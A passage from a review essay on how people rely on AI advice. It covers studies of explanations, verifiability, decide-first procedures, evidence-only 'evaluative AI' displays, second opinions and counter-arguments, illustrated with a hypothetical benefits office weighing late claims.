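These figures may not carry over to a benefits office. They are averages over all cases, including many in which the reader already agreed with the AI and had little reason to change their answer. Officers may be less certain when they disagree with the AI, which would leave more room for an explanation to help or harm. The closest match in Khanna and colleagues' data is two groups of students: those who were wrong at first when the AI was right, and those who were right at first when the AI was wrong. With explanations, the first group gained 13.9 points and the second lost 14.4, for a break-even of 51%. This is about what we would expect if explanations were equally persuasive whether the AI was right or wrong.

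The students also chose among five drugs, so they and the AI could disagree and both be wrong, which can't happen when the only options are to allow or refuse a claim. They also saw only one source of advice. When an officer sees both outputs, each with its reasons, the persuasive effects of the explanations might partly cancel out.

If the break-even is near 50%, the office should explain whichever output is more likely to be right in the conflict at hand. It is hard to know which one that is, and the software's reported confidence may not help. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems. When the players and an AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers worked little better than chance.

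### People check when checking is cheap

Readers can use an explanation to check the recommendation, though the break-even calculation assumes they simply react to the explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. On this view, people often choose to overrely on AI to save effort, and an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

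In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people followed wrong recommendations about as often with explanations as without them. On harder mazes, people who saw explanations followed wrong recommendations less often. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. People also relied less on wrong recommendations when a correct answer earned them more money, which supports the idea that effort and reward affect how much people check.

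An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose the office's software is wrong on 10% of claims, and each wrong ruling later creates an hour of extra work for the officer. If a check always reveals a mistake, checking prevents an average of 6 minutes of extra work per claim. An officer who has to spend 15 minutes on the phone with the hospital loses time by checking, but one who can read the hospital letter in a minute saves time. If the software improves until it is wrong on only 2% of claims, the average falls to 1.2 minutes. Officers then have less reason to check, even though the remaining mistakes are just as serious for the claimants.

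This account could also explain why so many earlier experiments found no benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of a reading test in which checking the AI's explanation takes about as much effort as working through the passage. Readers willing to do that much work might as well answer the question alone, and the rest will accept the AI's answer.

### Explanations that let the reader verify the answer

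*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets the reader verify the recommendation. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its recommendation, for example by listing the facts that influenced it most. Such a list can be accurate and still give the reader no way to tell whether the recommendation is right.

An AI asked whether a maze has a route to the exit might say yes and draw the route. Finding a route can take a long search, but anyone can follow the drawn line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

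They sorted 29 earlier experimental tasks by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In the five tasks where people could verify it, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24 tasks. In those three, it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

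Fok and Weld's theory fits the existing results almost too well. They proposed it to explain them, and they decided themselves which explanations counted as verifiable. Experiments would test the theory better if researchers classified the explanations before collecting data.

The theory does explain how even a poor AI could be useful. In one of its examples, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always reveal whether its answer is right. The person accepts the right answers and solves the rest alone, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. No break-even applies here, because wrong recommendations do no harm.

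Few real explanations come close to this. Khanna and colleagues describe a 68-year-old patient who has had a heart attack and needs a drug for abnormal blood fats. GPT-4o gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the right drug and fenofibrate 30%. Its explanation listed the patient's test results, which a student could compare with the file. It also included the claim that drugs like atorvastatin should come first for such patients, which was a large part of the basis for the choice. A student who didn't already know whether that claim was true couldn't verify it from the file.

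An explanation may also let the reader verify only part of a decision. If the AI's route through a maze hits a wall, that doesn't prove that no other route exists. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, in which the AI names the nearest one and draws the path to it. They predict that this wouldn't help much, because the reader can't tell whether another exit is closer. Drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, they predict, because the reader could compare them. In the benefits office, the two dates prove that the claim was late, but the decision to refuse it also depends on whether anything excuses the delay.

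Some questions have no answer that one person could prove to another. Fok and Weld borrow this idea from research on how groups solve problems. When one member of a group solves a mathematical puzzle, the others can usually recognise that the answer is right, but they can't do this for a question of taste or values. If the law doesn't settle whether the hospital stay excuses the delay, no explanation could prove which ruling is right.

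By this reasoning, it matters less whether an explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer. A language model's written reasons may have little to do with the computation behind its recommendation, but an officer who can check each step against the file can still use them. Faithful explanations matter more to auditors and engineers, who want to predict how the system will behave.

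### Law-school questions

Cohen and colleagues found that explanations clearly helped when they switched from visual puzzles to logic questions from the LSAT, an admission test for American law schools. They divided 80 students into four groups of 20. Each student answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six and wrong on four.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
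|---|---|---|---|
| nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

"Recovered" means that the student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one. The AI's explanations made students more likely to agree with its right answers and to recover from its wrong ones, so on these figures explanations would help however accurate the AI was. Students who read them were the only group to do better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time, but they corrected fewer than half of its mistakes.

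The group with better recovery corrected 38 of 80 mistakes, compared with 22 of 80 for students who saw only the answer. Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for recovery as for overall accuracy, which looks like a copying error, so it is unclear how strong the evidence on recovery is. The gain in overall accuracy is large, but the study had 20 students per group and only four wrong answers, so it needs repeating.

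An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. This would fit the verification account if Fok and Weld had not classified an earlier experiment's explanations of logic questions as unverifiable. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that earlier research, and those explanations helped much less than ChatGPT-5's. Perhaps whether a reader can verify an answer depends on how well the explanation is written as well as on the type of question.

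The results were different for visual puzzles. In a second puzzle experiment with 100 students, those who read the AI's explanations recovered from 16.2% of its mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw its probabilities. The differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance, and the two groups saw answers from different AI models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation is hard to match to a pattern of shapes, whereas an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words.

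The trivia tournament offers some further support. Gor and colleagues found that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues in the question. But the AI systems wrote their own explanations, which were not randomly assigned, so systems that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. Teams also trusted explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better guide to whether the AI was right.

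### Hard to find and hard to judge

Explanations help most on hard mazes, but an online experiment suggests that this pattern can reverse for other kinds of decisions. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from a list of five. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most.

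Zhang and colleagues measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it when they had no help. On the easiest biographies, people who saw highlights agreed with wrong predictions less often than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as the biographies became harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights agreed with wrong predictions slightly more often. The trend was statistically significant, but only modestly, and it rests on 14 biographies. Even on the easiest biographies, people with highlights chose the AI's wrong answer more often than people who had no AI.

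The two experiments used different kinds of difficulty. Larger mazes take more effort, but anyone who keeps going will find a definite answer and recognise it. The harder biographies fit several professions, though they take no longer to read. If readers couldn't tell which profession is right even after careful thought, highlighting words won't help them tell.

An explanation may help with some parts of a benefits claim more than others. An officer might have to search hundreds of pages to find out when a claimant entered hospital, and an explanation that names the page would make the answer quick to check. Deciding whether the hospital stay excuses the claimant's delay could remain just as hard, even after the officer has found every relevant document.

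### Reading the explanation instead of the evidence

A short explanation makes checking easier only if people use it to check, and they may read it instead of the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 208 online workers, who each judged eight factual claims with an AI's help. The AI gave a verdict and a number for how certain it was, and participants could click to open the two documents these were based on. Some participants also read a prose explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

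Participants named the documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong and with or without an explanation. But they used the documents less often when they had a prose explanation. They went back to the documents when an explanation seemed incomplete or flawed, which gives little protection against a wrong explanation that is fluent. People who trusted the AI more tended to rely more on its explanations and less on the documents.

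The documents were also unusually easy to reach because they opened in the same window. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with links to outside sources, in which people clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time. A paragraph that summarises the hospital letter could therefore make an officer less likely to open the letter, especially if it is in another system.

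## Does it help to make reviewers decide first, or to show evidence without a recommendation?

If reviewers rely on a recommendation and its explanation instead of the file, an institution can have them decide before they see the recommendation, or show them the evidence without one.

### Delaying the suggestion

Doctors sometimes use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the same idea to AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others made people decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

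| Design | Chose the AI's wrong ingredient when the AI was wrong | Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Chose the right ingredient, all meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| no AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| suggestion at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| suggestion held back | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Holding back the AI's suggestion reduced overreliance, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, so it must have fallen on meals where the AI was right, from about 72% to 67% judging by the averages.

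Buçinca and colleagues pooled the results for all three ways of holding back the suggestion and found no significant differences between them. Making reviewers decide first may therefore work no better than making them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

### Matching faces

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested the effect of showing people a real AI model's advice after they had made their own decision. People judged whether two photographs showed the same person, a task on which the software was 92.5% accurate. In one experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with the software's answer shown from the start. For another 40, they decided first and saw the software's answer only if it differed from theirs.

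People were more accurate with either form of help than without it. They were right about 92.3% of the time when they saw the AI's answer from the start and 93.2% when they decided first, but the difference was not significant. The table breaks down their errors as shares of all judgments.

| Error | Answer shown from the start | Decide first |
|---|---|---|
| rejected the software's right answer | 5.6% | 4.0% |
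| gave the same wrong answer as the software | 2.1% | 2.8% |

Deciding first is supposed to reduce the second kind of error, but in this experiment that error became more common. Kokje and colleagues nevertheless conclude that delayed advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance. For this experiment, they base that conclusion on the pairs where advice appeared. In the decide-first condition, those were all pairs where the person's first answer differed from the software's, so agreement was bound to look lower. Over all pairs, people gave the software's answer 91% of the time when they decided first and 89% when they saw it from the start.

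People used the advice well when they saw it. The software was right in about 64% of the disagreements, and people switched to its answer 59% of the time when it was right but only 16% of the time when it was wrong. The problem was errors that the person and the software shared. In 26% of the cases where the software was wrong, the person's first answer was the same wrong answer, so no advice appeared and the person had no second look. In the benefits office, an officer who overlooks the hospital letter would agree with a rule component that ignores it, so a system that shows only disagreements would show the officer nothing.

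These results come from just three software errors per person in each condition, and the participants didn't check identities for a living.

In another of the experiments, 80 people could press a key to see the software's answer. They did so for 27% of the pairs, probably when they were unsure, and then followed the answer more often than people who saw it automatically. They did worse on pairs where the software was right and they hadn't asked for its answer. Letting reviewers choose when to get advice didn't improve their overall accuracy either.

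### Where to put an AI summary

A display can also show the machine's output after the evidence without requiring a decision in between. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 278 people who rated four products that a friend wanted them to buy. After reading the seller's description, participants saw an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order, and gave a new rating at each step. The researchers edited the summaries to be entirely positive or entirely negative, so some contradicted the reviews.

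On a five-point scale, the summary moved people's opinion of a product by about 0.9 points in its direction when they read it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when they read it after. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of order to anchoring, but a sensible reader might show the same pattern. Someone who has just read four reviews has less to learn from a summary of reviews, while someone who started with the summary can still learn a lot from the reviews. Either way, an office that wants the hospital letter to count for more than a summary of it should show the letter first. The experiment can't show whether this would improve decisions, because the ratings had no right answer.

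People also seemed to underestimate the summary's influence. It moved their opinion more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 16%. The gap is only suggestive, because helpfulness and influence aren't quite the same.

### The costs of deciding first

Recording a decision first takes time, and some reviewers have little time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people chose medications under time pressure. Those who saw the AI's recommendation before deciding were faster than those who saw it afterwards, and about as accurate.

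Reviewers may also dislike the extra steps. Buçinca and colleagues report that the designs that reduced overreliance the most received the worst ratings, though the average ratings support this only weakly. People rated the designs that held the suggestion back as more complex, but they rated their wish to use the system often at 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.8 when the suggestion appeared at once. That difference was not significant. The stronger evidence is that people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong.

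A late suggestion may not help everyone. Buçinca and colleagues also measured how much people enjoy mental effort. Among those who enjoy it, a late suggestion raised how often they chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement when the AI was wrong, from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. But both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the right ingredient, so the gap between them may be small.

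People who decide first may become attached to their answer. Cohen and colleagues looked at 206 cases from their visual puzzles in which a student's first answer differed from the AI's. Students switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% when they were most confident. The confident students may have been stubborn, or they may have had good reason to keep their answers. The analysis adjusted for whether each answer was right, but students couldn't see which answers were right, so the adjustment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

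Time pressure seems to strengthen people's attachment to their first answer. In a study by Cao and colleagues, cited by Mastrianni and colleagues, people who saw recommendations only after making a first decision were more likely to change it when they had more time. In the experiments by Rastogi and colleagues described earlier, more time instead helped people move away from the machine's answer. Hurried reviewers may stay with whichever answer came first. If so, having them decide first makes their own answer the anchor instead of the machine's. In the dermatology experiments, the order made no clear difference to final accuracy.

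### Miller's proposal

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that a decide-first procedure still ends with a recommendation and reasons for that option alone. He compares two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Miller thinks a decide-first system works like Bluster, except that you make your own decision before you get the recommendation. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, and will do the same for any alternative you suggest.

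Miller's alternative, *evaluative AI*, works like Prudence. The system may help the reviewer narrow down the options. The reviewer then chooses one to examine, sees the evidence for and against it, and repeats this with other options before deciding. An officer inclined to refuse the late claim would see that the two dates and the 30-day limit support refusal, while the hospital stay counts against it. The officer could then ask for the evidence on allowing the claim.

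Miller's argument draws on research into how experts decide, including Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best trainees quickly formed a view and then looked for evidence against it. An ordinary AI explanation is of little use in finding such evidence, because it mostly supports the recommendation.

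Miller acknowledges that the approach will probably take more effort and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He intends it for fairly serious decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. It might not suit a benefits office that handles hundreds of claims a day, though the office could use it for the few that are disputed.

### Scoring the evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a display using a score called *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis *h* and a fact *x* about the case, the score is

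weight of evidence = ln [P(x given h) / P(x given not h)]

A positive score means the fact is more common when the hypothesis is true, and so supports it. A negative score means the fact counts against the hypothesis, and zero means it makes no difference.

Suppose that 30% of claims that deserve approval involve a hospital stay, compared with 10% of claims that deserve refusal. A hospital stay then scores ln(0.30 / 0.10) = 1.10 as evidence for approval. Suppose also that 5% of claims that deserve approval are late, compared with 40% of claims that deserve refusal. Lateness then scores ln(0.05 / 0.40) = −2.08. A late claim with a hospital stay scores −0.98 in total, which multiplies the odds that it deserves approval by 0.375. If half of all claims deserve approval, the probability that this one does is 27%. If 80% of all claims do, the probability is 60%. A reviewer who looks only at the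 scores can't tell which probability applies.

Adding the scores is valid only if the facts are independent of each other, both among claims that deserve approval and among claims that don't. Here they are probably not independent, because a hospital stay can cause the delay. Suppose lateness is equally common in deserving and undeserving claims from people who were in hospital. Lateness should then score zero once the officer knows about the hospital stay. The correct total is 1.10, so if deserving and undeserving claims are equally common overall, the probability that this claim deserves approval is 75% instead of 27%.

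In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose a richer structure in which one piece of evidence can support or attack another, so the hospital letter could weaken the argument based on lateness. They have not yet tested it with users.

### Does evidence alone lead to better decisions?

In the main experiment by Le and colleagues, 302 online participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence about that price. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third, the evidence-only group, saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The experiment measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probability a person states and the truth, so lower is better.

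| Display | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with right predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| evidence for the hidden prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| evidence for all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

Showing evidence for all three prices cut overreliance by 21 points and raised underreliance by 7, compared with showing the prediction. It also gave the best Brier score and took no longer.

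The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them, which favours any display that makes people rely on the model less. If people reacted in the same way to a better model, the 7-point loss would outweigh the 21-point gain once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. This calculation assumes that everyone who avoided a wrong prediction found the right price. If some didn't, the threshold would be lower. The study also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the evidence helped people at all.

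In Kornowicz's *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), 375 people in Germany each read 20 facts about four individuals and estimated how likely each individual was to earn more than the median income. One group had to click buttons to see the evidence for and against, in keeping with Miller's idea that the reviewer should stay in control.

| Shown | Brier score | Seconds per case |
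|---|---|---|
| nothing from the AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Evidence on request had the worst average score, although Kornowicz had predicted it would lead to the best decisions. Its score was not far from the 0.25 that a person would get by always answering 50%. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, and scores based on four cases per person are noisy. But people took significantly longer with the displays that included evidence than with the recommendation alone.

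Only 57 of the 91 people who could request evidence opened it in every round. When participants described how they had decided, those with any kind of AI help mentioned fewer facts about the individuals than those without it. Kornowicz suspects that participants with AI help had left some of their thinking to the AI, though they also had the AI help to write about.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested a related display on 35 clinicians, who had limited time to decide whether injured children in simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians made better decisions with a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than with no AI. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but their decisions also did not differ significantly between the two displays. The recommendation came at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already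 made up their minds, so it worked much like a decide-first procedure. Some valued it as a check, while others thought it lacked nuance and might bias them.

### A lower threshold for evidence

Benk and Miller compared how designs affected the criterion, or evidence threshold. Their 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, doing ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. GPT-4's advice was right 70% of the time.

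People who saw a recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower than people who had no AI. The drop was 0.34 when the recommendation came with an explanation and 0.21 when people could also explore other interpretations. With evidence alone, the drop was 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the designs. In the invented benefits office at the start, a drop of 0.34 meant that 11 more of every 100 entitled claimants lost their benefits.

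Showing evidence alone differs fairly clearly from showing a recommendation with an explanation. Its difference from showing a bare recommendation is unclear, because the two estimates are only 0.10 apart and each has a standard error of 0.06. The result therefore supports leaving out a recommendation and its explanation together more strongly than leaving out a bare recommendation.

Whether a lower criterion is a bias also depends on the criterion people start with. The baseline criterion in Benk and Miller's analysis was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. If about half of the puzzles contained the theme and both errors were equally serious, a somewhat lower criterion would have been an improvement. A change in the criterion is easier to criticize when one error is much worse than the other, as when police wrongly identify someone as a suspect.

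Benk and Miller also argue that expertise gives no protection, because people who knew more about the task were better at it but had much the same criterion as those who knew less. That doesn't show that recommendations shifted both groups' criteria equally. The participants were also lay people, so the "experts" were only the more knowledgeable among them.

People took longest when they saw only the evidence, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds when they saw only a recommendation. At those rates, reviewing 1,000 cases would take about five and a half hours longer with evidence alone.

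### Is the evidence a recommendation in disguise?

Someone has to choose which evidence to show and in what order, and those choices can favour one answer. Miller's own prototype for diagnosing skin lesions lists seven possible conditions and puts the three most likely in bold. Although it doesn't recommend a single diagnosis, a doctor may never examine the other four. If the right diagnosis is among those four, the bold type could do as much harm as a wrong recommendation.

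Reviewers can also work out the model's prediction by adding up the scores. If all the options are equally common beforehand, the prediction is the option with the highest total. For one house in the study by Le and colleagues, all the evidence on a medium price was positive, and the evidence against a high price was strong. Every participant with the evidence-only display chose medium, but the right answer was high.

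Reviewers who choose which hypothesis to examine can still defer to the AI's scores. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a skin-cancer tool that shows scored evidence only for the diagnosis the user selects. A user could still click through all seven diagnoses and take the one with the best scores. In one version, the evidence consists of highlighted image regions with labels such as "Feature 3", so the user has little besides the scores to judge by.

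Yin and colleagues want the system to rank the options, with the ranking described as the system's "preferences" rather than a final decision. In their example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at a strength of 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator at 0.31. They also set conditions for a fair ranking, for instance that two options with identical evidence must rank equally. These conditions don't control what a reader notices first, and when one option ranks highest, many reviewers will probably treat it as the recommendation.

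Still, showing evidence alone differs in practice from giving a recommendation. In a smaller follow-up by Le and colleagues, people noticed when two prices had similar support and said they were unsure. A single recommendation would have hidden how close the choice was. An office could steer reviewers even less by listing evidence in a fixed order, such as by date, and leaving out the totals. None of these experiments varied the order of the evidence, so nobody knows how much this would help.

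Yin and colleagues would also let reviewers challenge the weights, and Le and colleagues suggest that reviewers discount facts they consider irrelevant. An officer who thinks the hospital stay fully excuses the delay could set the weight of lateness to zero. In the example above, this would raise the chance that the claim deserves approval from 27% to 75%, and the display would then support approval instead of denial.

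## Does it help to show reviewers a second opinion or both sides of the case?

An office can show reviewers the AI's recommendation alongside something that may contradict it. This could be a *second opinion*, which is an answer from another person or AI system, or a *counter-argument*, which gives reasons the recommendation may be wrong. The office could also hold a *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite decisions and the reviewer chooses between them. Unlike an evidence-only display, all three show the reviewer at least one proposed decision.

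### A second opinion on every case

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 428 online workers to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI recommended an answer for each review and was right on 15 of the 20. Some workers also saw the answer of a peer, another worker who had judged the same reviews alone. The researchers picked peers who agreed with the AI about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time.

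Workers who always saw a second opinion relied less on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. With the peers who agreed with the AI most often, overreliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6.1. That looks like a good trade, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the net effect on accuracy was

0.25 × 12.0 − 0.75 × 6.1 = −1.6 points

Lu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy. If people reacted the same way to other systems, this kind of second opinion would raise accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 66% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

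Part of the problem was that the peers weren't very accurate. The best group was right on an estimated 72% of the reviews, the middle group on 52% and the last group on 42%, based on how often they agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. When a peer from the two weaker groups disagreed with the AI, the AI was right about 73% of the time, hardly less than its usual 75%. Disagreement from a peer in the best group was a useful warning, because the AI was right in only 57% of those cases.

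Workers had to guess how good their peers were, and they reacted to disagreement from all three groups of peers. When one of the best peers disagreed with the AI, the odds that a worker would follow it fell by about 70% if the AI was right and 68% if it was wrong. Agreement from a peer didn't make workers follow the AI more.

In a second experiment with 516 workers, Lu and colleagues showed the same peer answers but told some workers that the answers came from another AI. The label made no significant difference. An office could expect a second AI to influence its officers about as much as a colleague would. Whether it would help them as much depends on whether its mistakes differ from the first AI's. The experiment couldn't test this because both groups saw the same answers.

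### A second opinion on request

The third experiment gave workers a button to request a peer's answer. Among all 336 participants, underreliance still rose for those who had the button, and the fall in overreliance was not significant. About 63% of the people with a button never pressed it.

Lu and colleagues found a more hopeful result among people who asked to see the answers of peers who mostly agreed with the AI. They matched 31 people who asked at least once with similar people who had no button for requesting peers' answers. Overreliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, with no significant rise in underreliance. Among 44 people who asked for the answers of peers who agreed with the AI less often, overreliance fell but underreliance rose.

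The researchers hadn't planned this comparison. They matched participants on age, education and a short reasoning test, but people who ask for help may still be more careful in ways these measures miss. Participants were also only slightly better than chance at choosing when to ask. In the high-agreement group, they asked for an opinion on 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

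### An argument for the other answer

A second opinion without reasons gives the reviewer nothing to check. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) added a second model's reasons for reaching the opposite answer. Their 178 participants tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, whose writers had seen only the hotel's name and website. The explanations highlighted words that counted towards "real" or "deceptive".

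Everyone saw the main model's predictions for 20 reviews. One group saw only the predictions, and another also saw the words that supported each one. A third saw those words along with a second model's opposite prediction and the words supporting it. A fourth saw the words for and against the main model's prediction, all taken from the main model.

People who saw the second model's dissent overrelied less than people who saw only the supporting explanation, and less than people who saw both kinds of evidence from one model. So it seems to matter that another model reached the opposite conclusion. The experiment can't show how much the second model's reasons added, because no group saw its verdict without them.

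Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, which Reingold and colleagues count as a success. But the researchers used only reviews on which the two models disagreed, and the main model was right on only 12 of the 20 (60%). A separate group of people who worked without any AI scored 61%. Because the model was no better than its users, relying on it less was unlikely to lower accuracy much. Underreliance must have risen, though. With 12 right predictions and eight wrong ones, if overreliance falls by 15 points and accuracy stays the same, underreliance has to rise by 10.

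People who saw both models' reasons agreed with the main model about as often as people who had never seen its predictions, so the second model's opposing reasons appear to have cancelled the effect of the main model's.

The two models disagreed on only 10% of the test reviews, so the researchers also looked for ways to produce a dissent when the models agreed. One method retrains a model on the case until it gives the opposite answer, which worked for about 80% of reviews with little loss of overall accuracy. But if the office can produce an objection to nearly every recommendation, an objection no longer suggests that anything is wrong. In a conflict case the office doesn't need to produce one, because the rule component and the model already disagree.

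### Arguing back only when trust is high

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) varied the explanation with the reviewer's trust, because a reviewer who already doubts the AI has little need for an argument against it. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed synthetic patients, with help from a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. A version that overstated its confidence was right 64% of the time. Participants made a decision, saw the AI's answer and decided again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

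Doctors' trust in the AI predicted their mistakes. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

One group saw a counter-argument whenever their trust rose above 8. It gave one or two reasons why the recommendation might be wrong, but the recommendation still stood. At those times, overreliance was 10–23% lower than in a group that never saw counter-arguments, depending on the task and the AI. The sum of overreliance and underreliance was 19–36% lower. The study's best-known figure, a reduction of up to 38% in inappropriate reliance, comes from a different experiment, in which people saw reasons in favour of the recommendation when their trust had fallen below 5.

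Because the sum of overreliance and underreliance fell by more than overreliance did, underreliance must also have fallen in at least some of the tasks. This is more encouraging than Lu and colleagues' result, where people simply became more suspicious. But the groups had only 20 or 30 people each, and the comparison covers only moments of high trust. A counter-argument early in the session can change who still trusts the AI later, so the high-trust moments in the two groups may come from different kinds of people.

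Counter-arguments worked less well when people saw them on every question. With the overconfident AI, people who always saw counter-arguments did worse in moments of high trust than people who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people stop examining counter-arguments closely when they always see them. A forced ten-second pause during high trust also reduced overreliance, so part of the benefit of counter-arguments may come from slowing people down.

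The researchers then tried the method with a real language model. The model answered each science question ten times, and its most common answer became the recommendation. If any of the ten attempts had reached the other answer, people whose trust was high at that moment also saw the reasoning from one of those attempts. Overreliance in moments of high trust was 42%, compared with 56% in a group that didn't see the extra reasoning. An advantage of this version is that the counter-argument appears only when the model's answers are divided.

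A benefits office would struggle to copy the method, because it depends on knowing how much each officer trusts the software at a given moment. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict trust from the record of right and wrong answers, but their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with the trust people reported. The office could ask officers for ratings, but participants based theirs on immediate feedback, which officers rarely get. The method may also be unfair, because two claimants with identical files could receive different rulings if only one of their officers trusted the software enough to be shown the objection.

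### Showing a system's parts separately

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test so far of what happens when reviewers can see that a system's components disagree. Its 240 participants had experience of buying or assessing used cars but weren't dealers. Each judged whether the asking prices in 16 German adverts were reasonable or too high. Three car experts determined the correct answers.

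The language model GPT-5.1 assessed every advert three times, once from the photos, once from specifications such as age and mileage, and once from both. The combined assessment served as the recommendation. Half of the participants saw only this recommendation, while the other half also saw the separate assessments. Some participants in each half also read explanations, which made four groups of 60.

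The researchers chose the adverts so that the recommendation was right 75% of the time both when the photos and specifications agreed and when they disagreed, so agreement between them was no guide to whether the recommendation was right in this experiment.

| Photo and specification assessments | Parts hidden | Parts shown |
|---|---|---|
| agree: followed right recommendation | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| agree: overrode wrong recommendation | 37.5% | 25.0% |
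| disagree: followed right recommendation | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| disagree: overrode wrong recommendation | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the separate assessments agree made people follow the recommendation more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing them disagree had no effect, although Mishra and colleagues had predicted that the assessments would help most in that case. When the assessments agreed, people were poor at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and they were no better at it when they could see the assessments (d', a signal detection measure of this ability, was 0.23 without them and 0.17 with them).

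Accuracy on the adverts where the parts agreed still rose by 3.8 points, because most of the recommendations were right. By the same calculation as before, showing the agreement would lower accuracy if the recommendations were right less than about 58% of the time. Across all adverts, showing the parts raised accuracy by 2.2 points, but this increase was not statistically significant.

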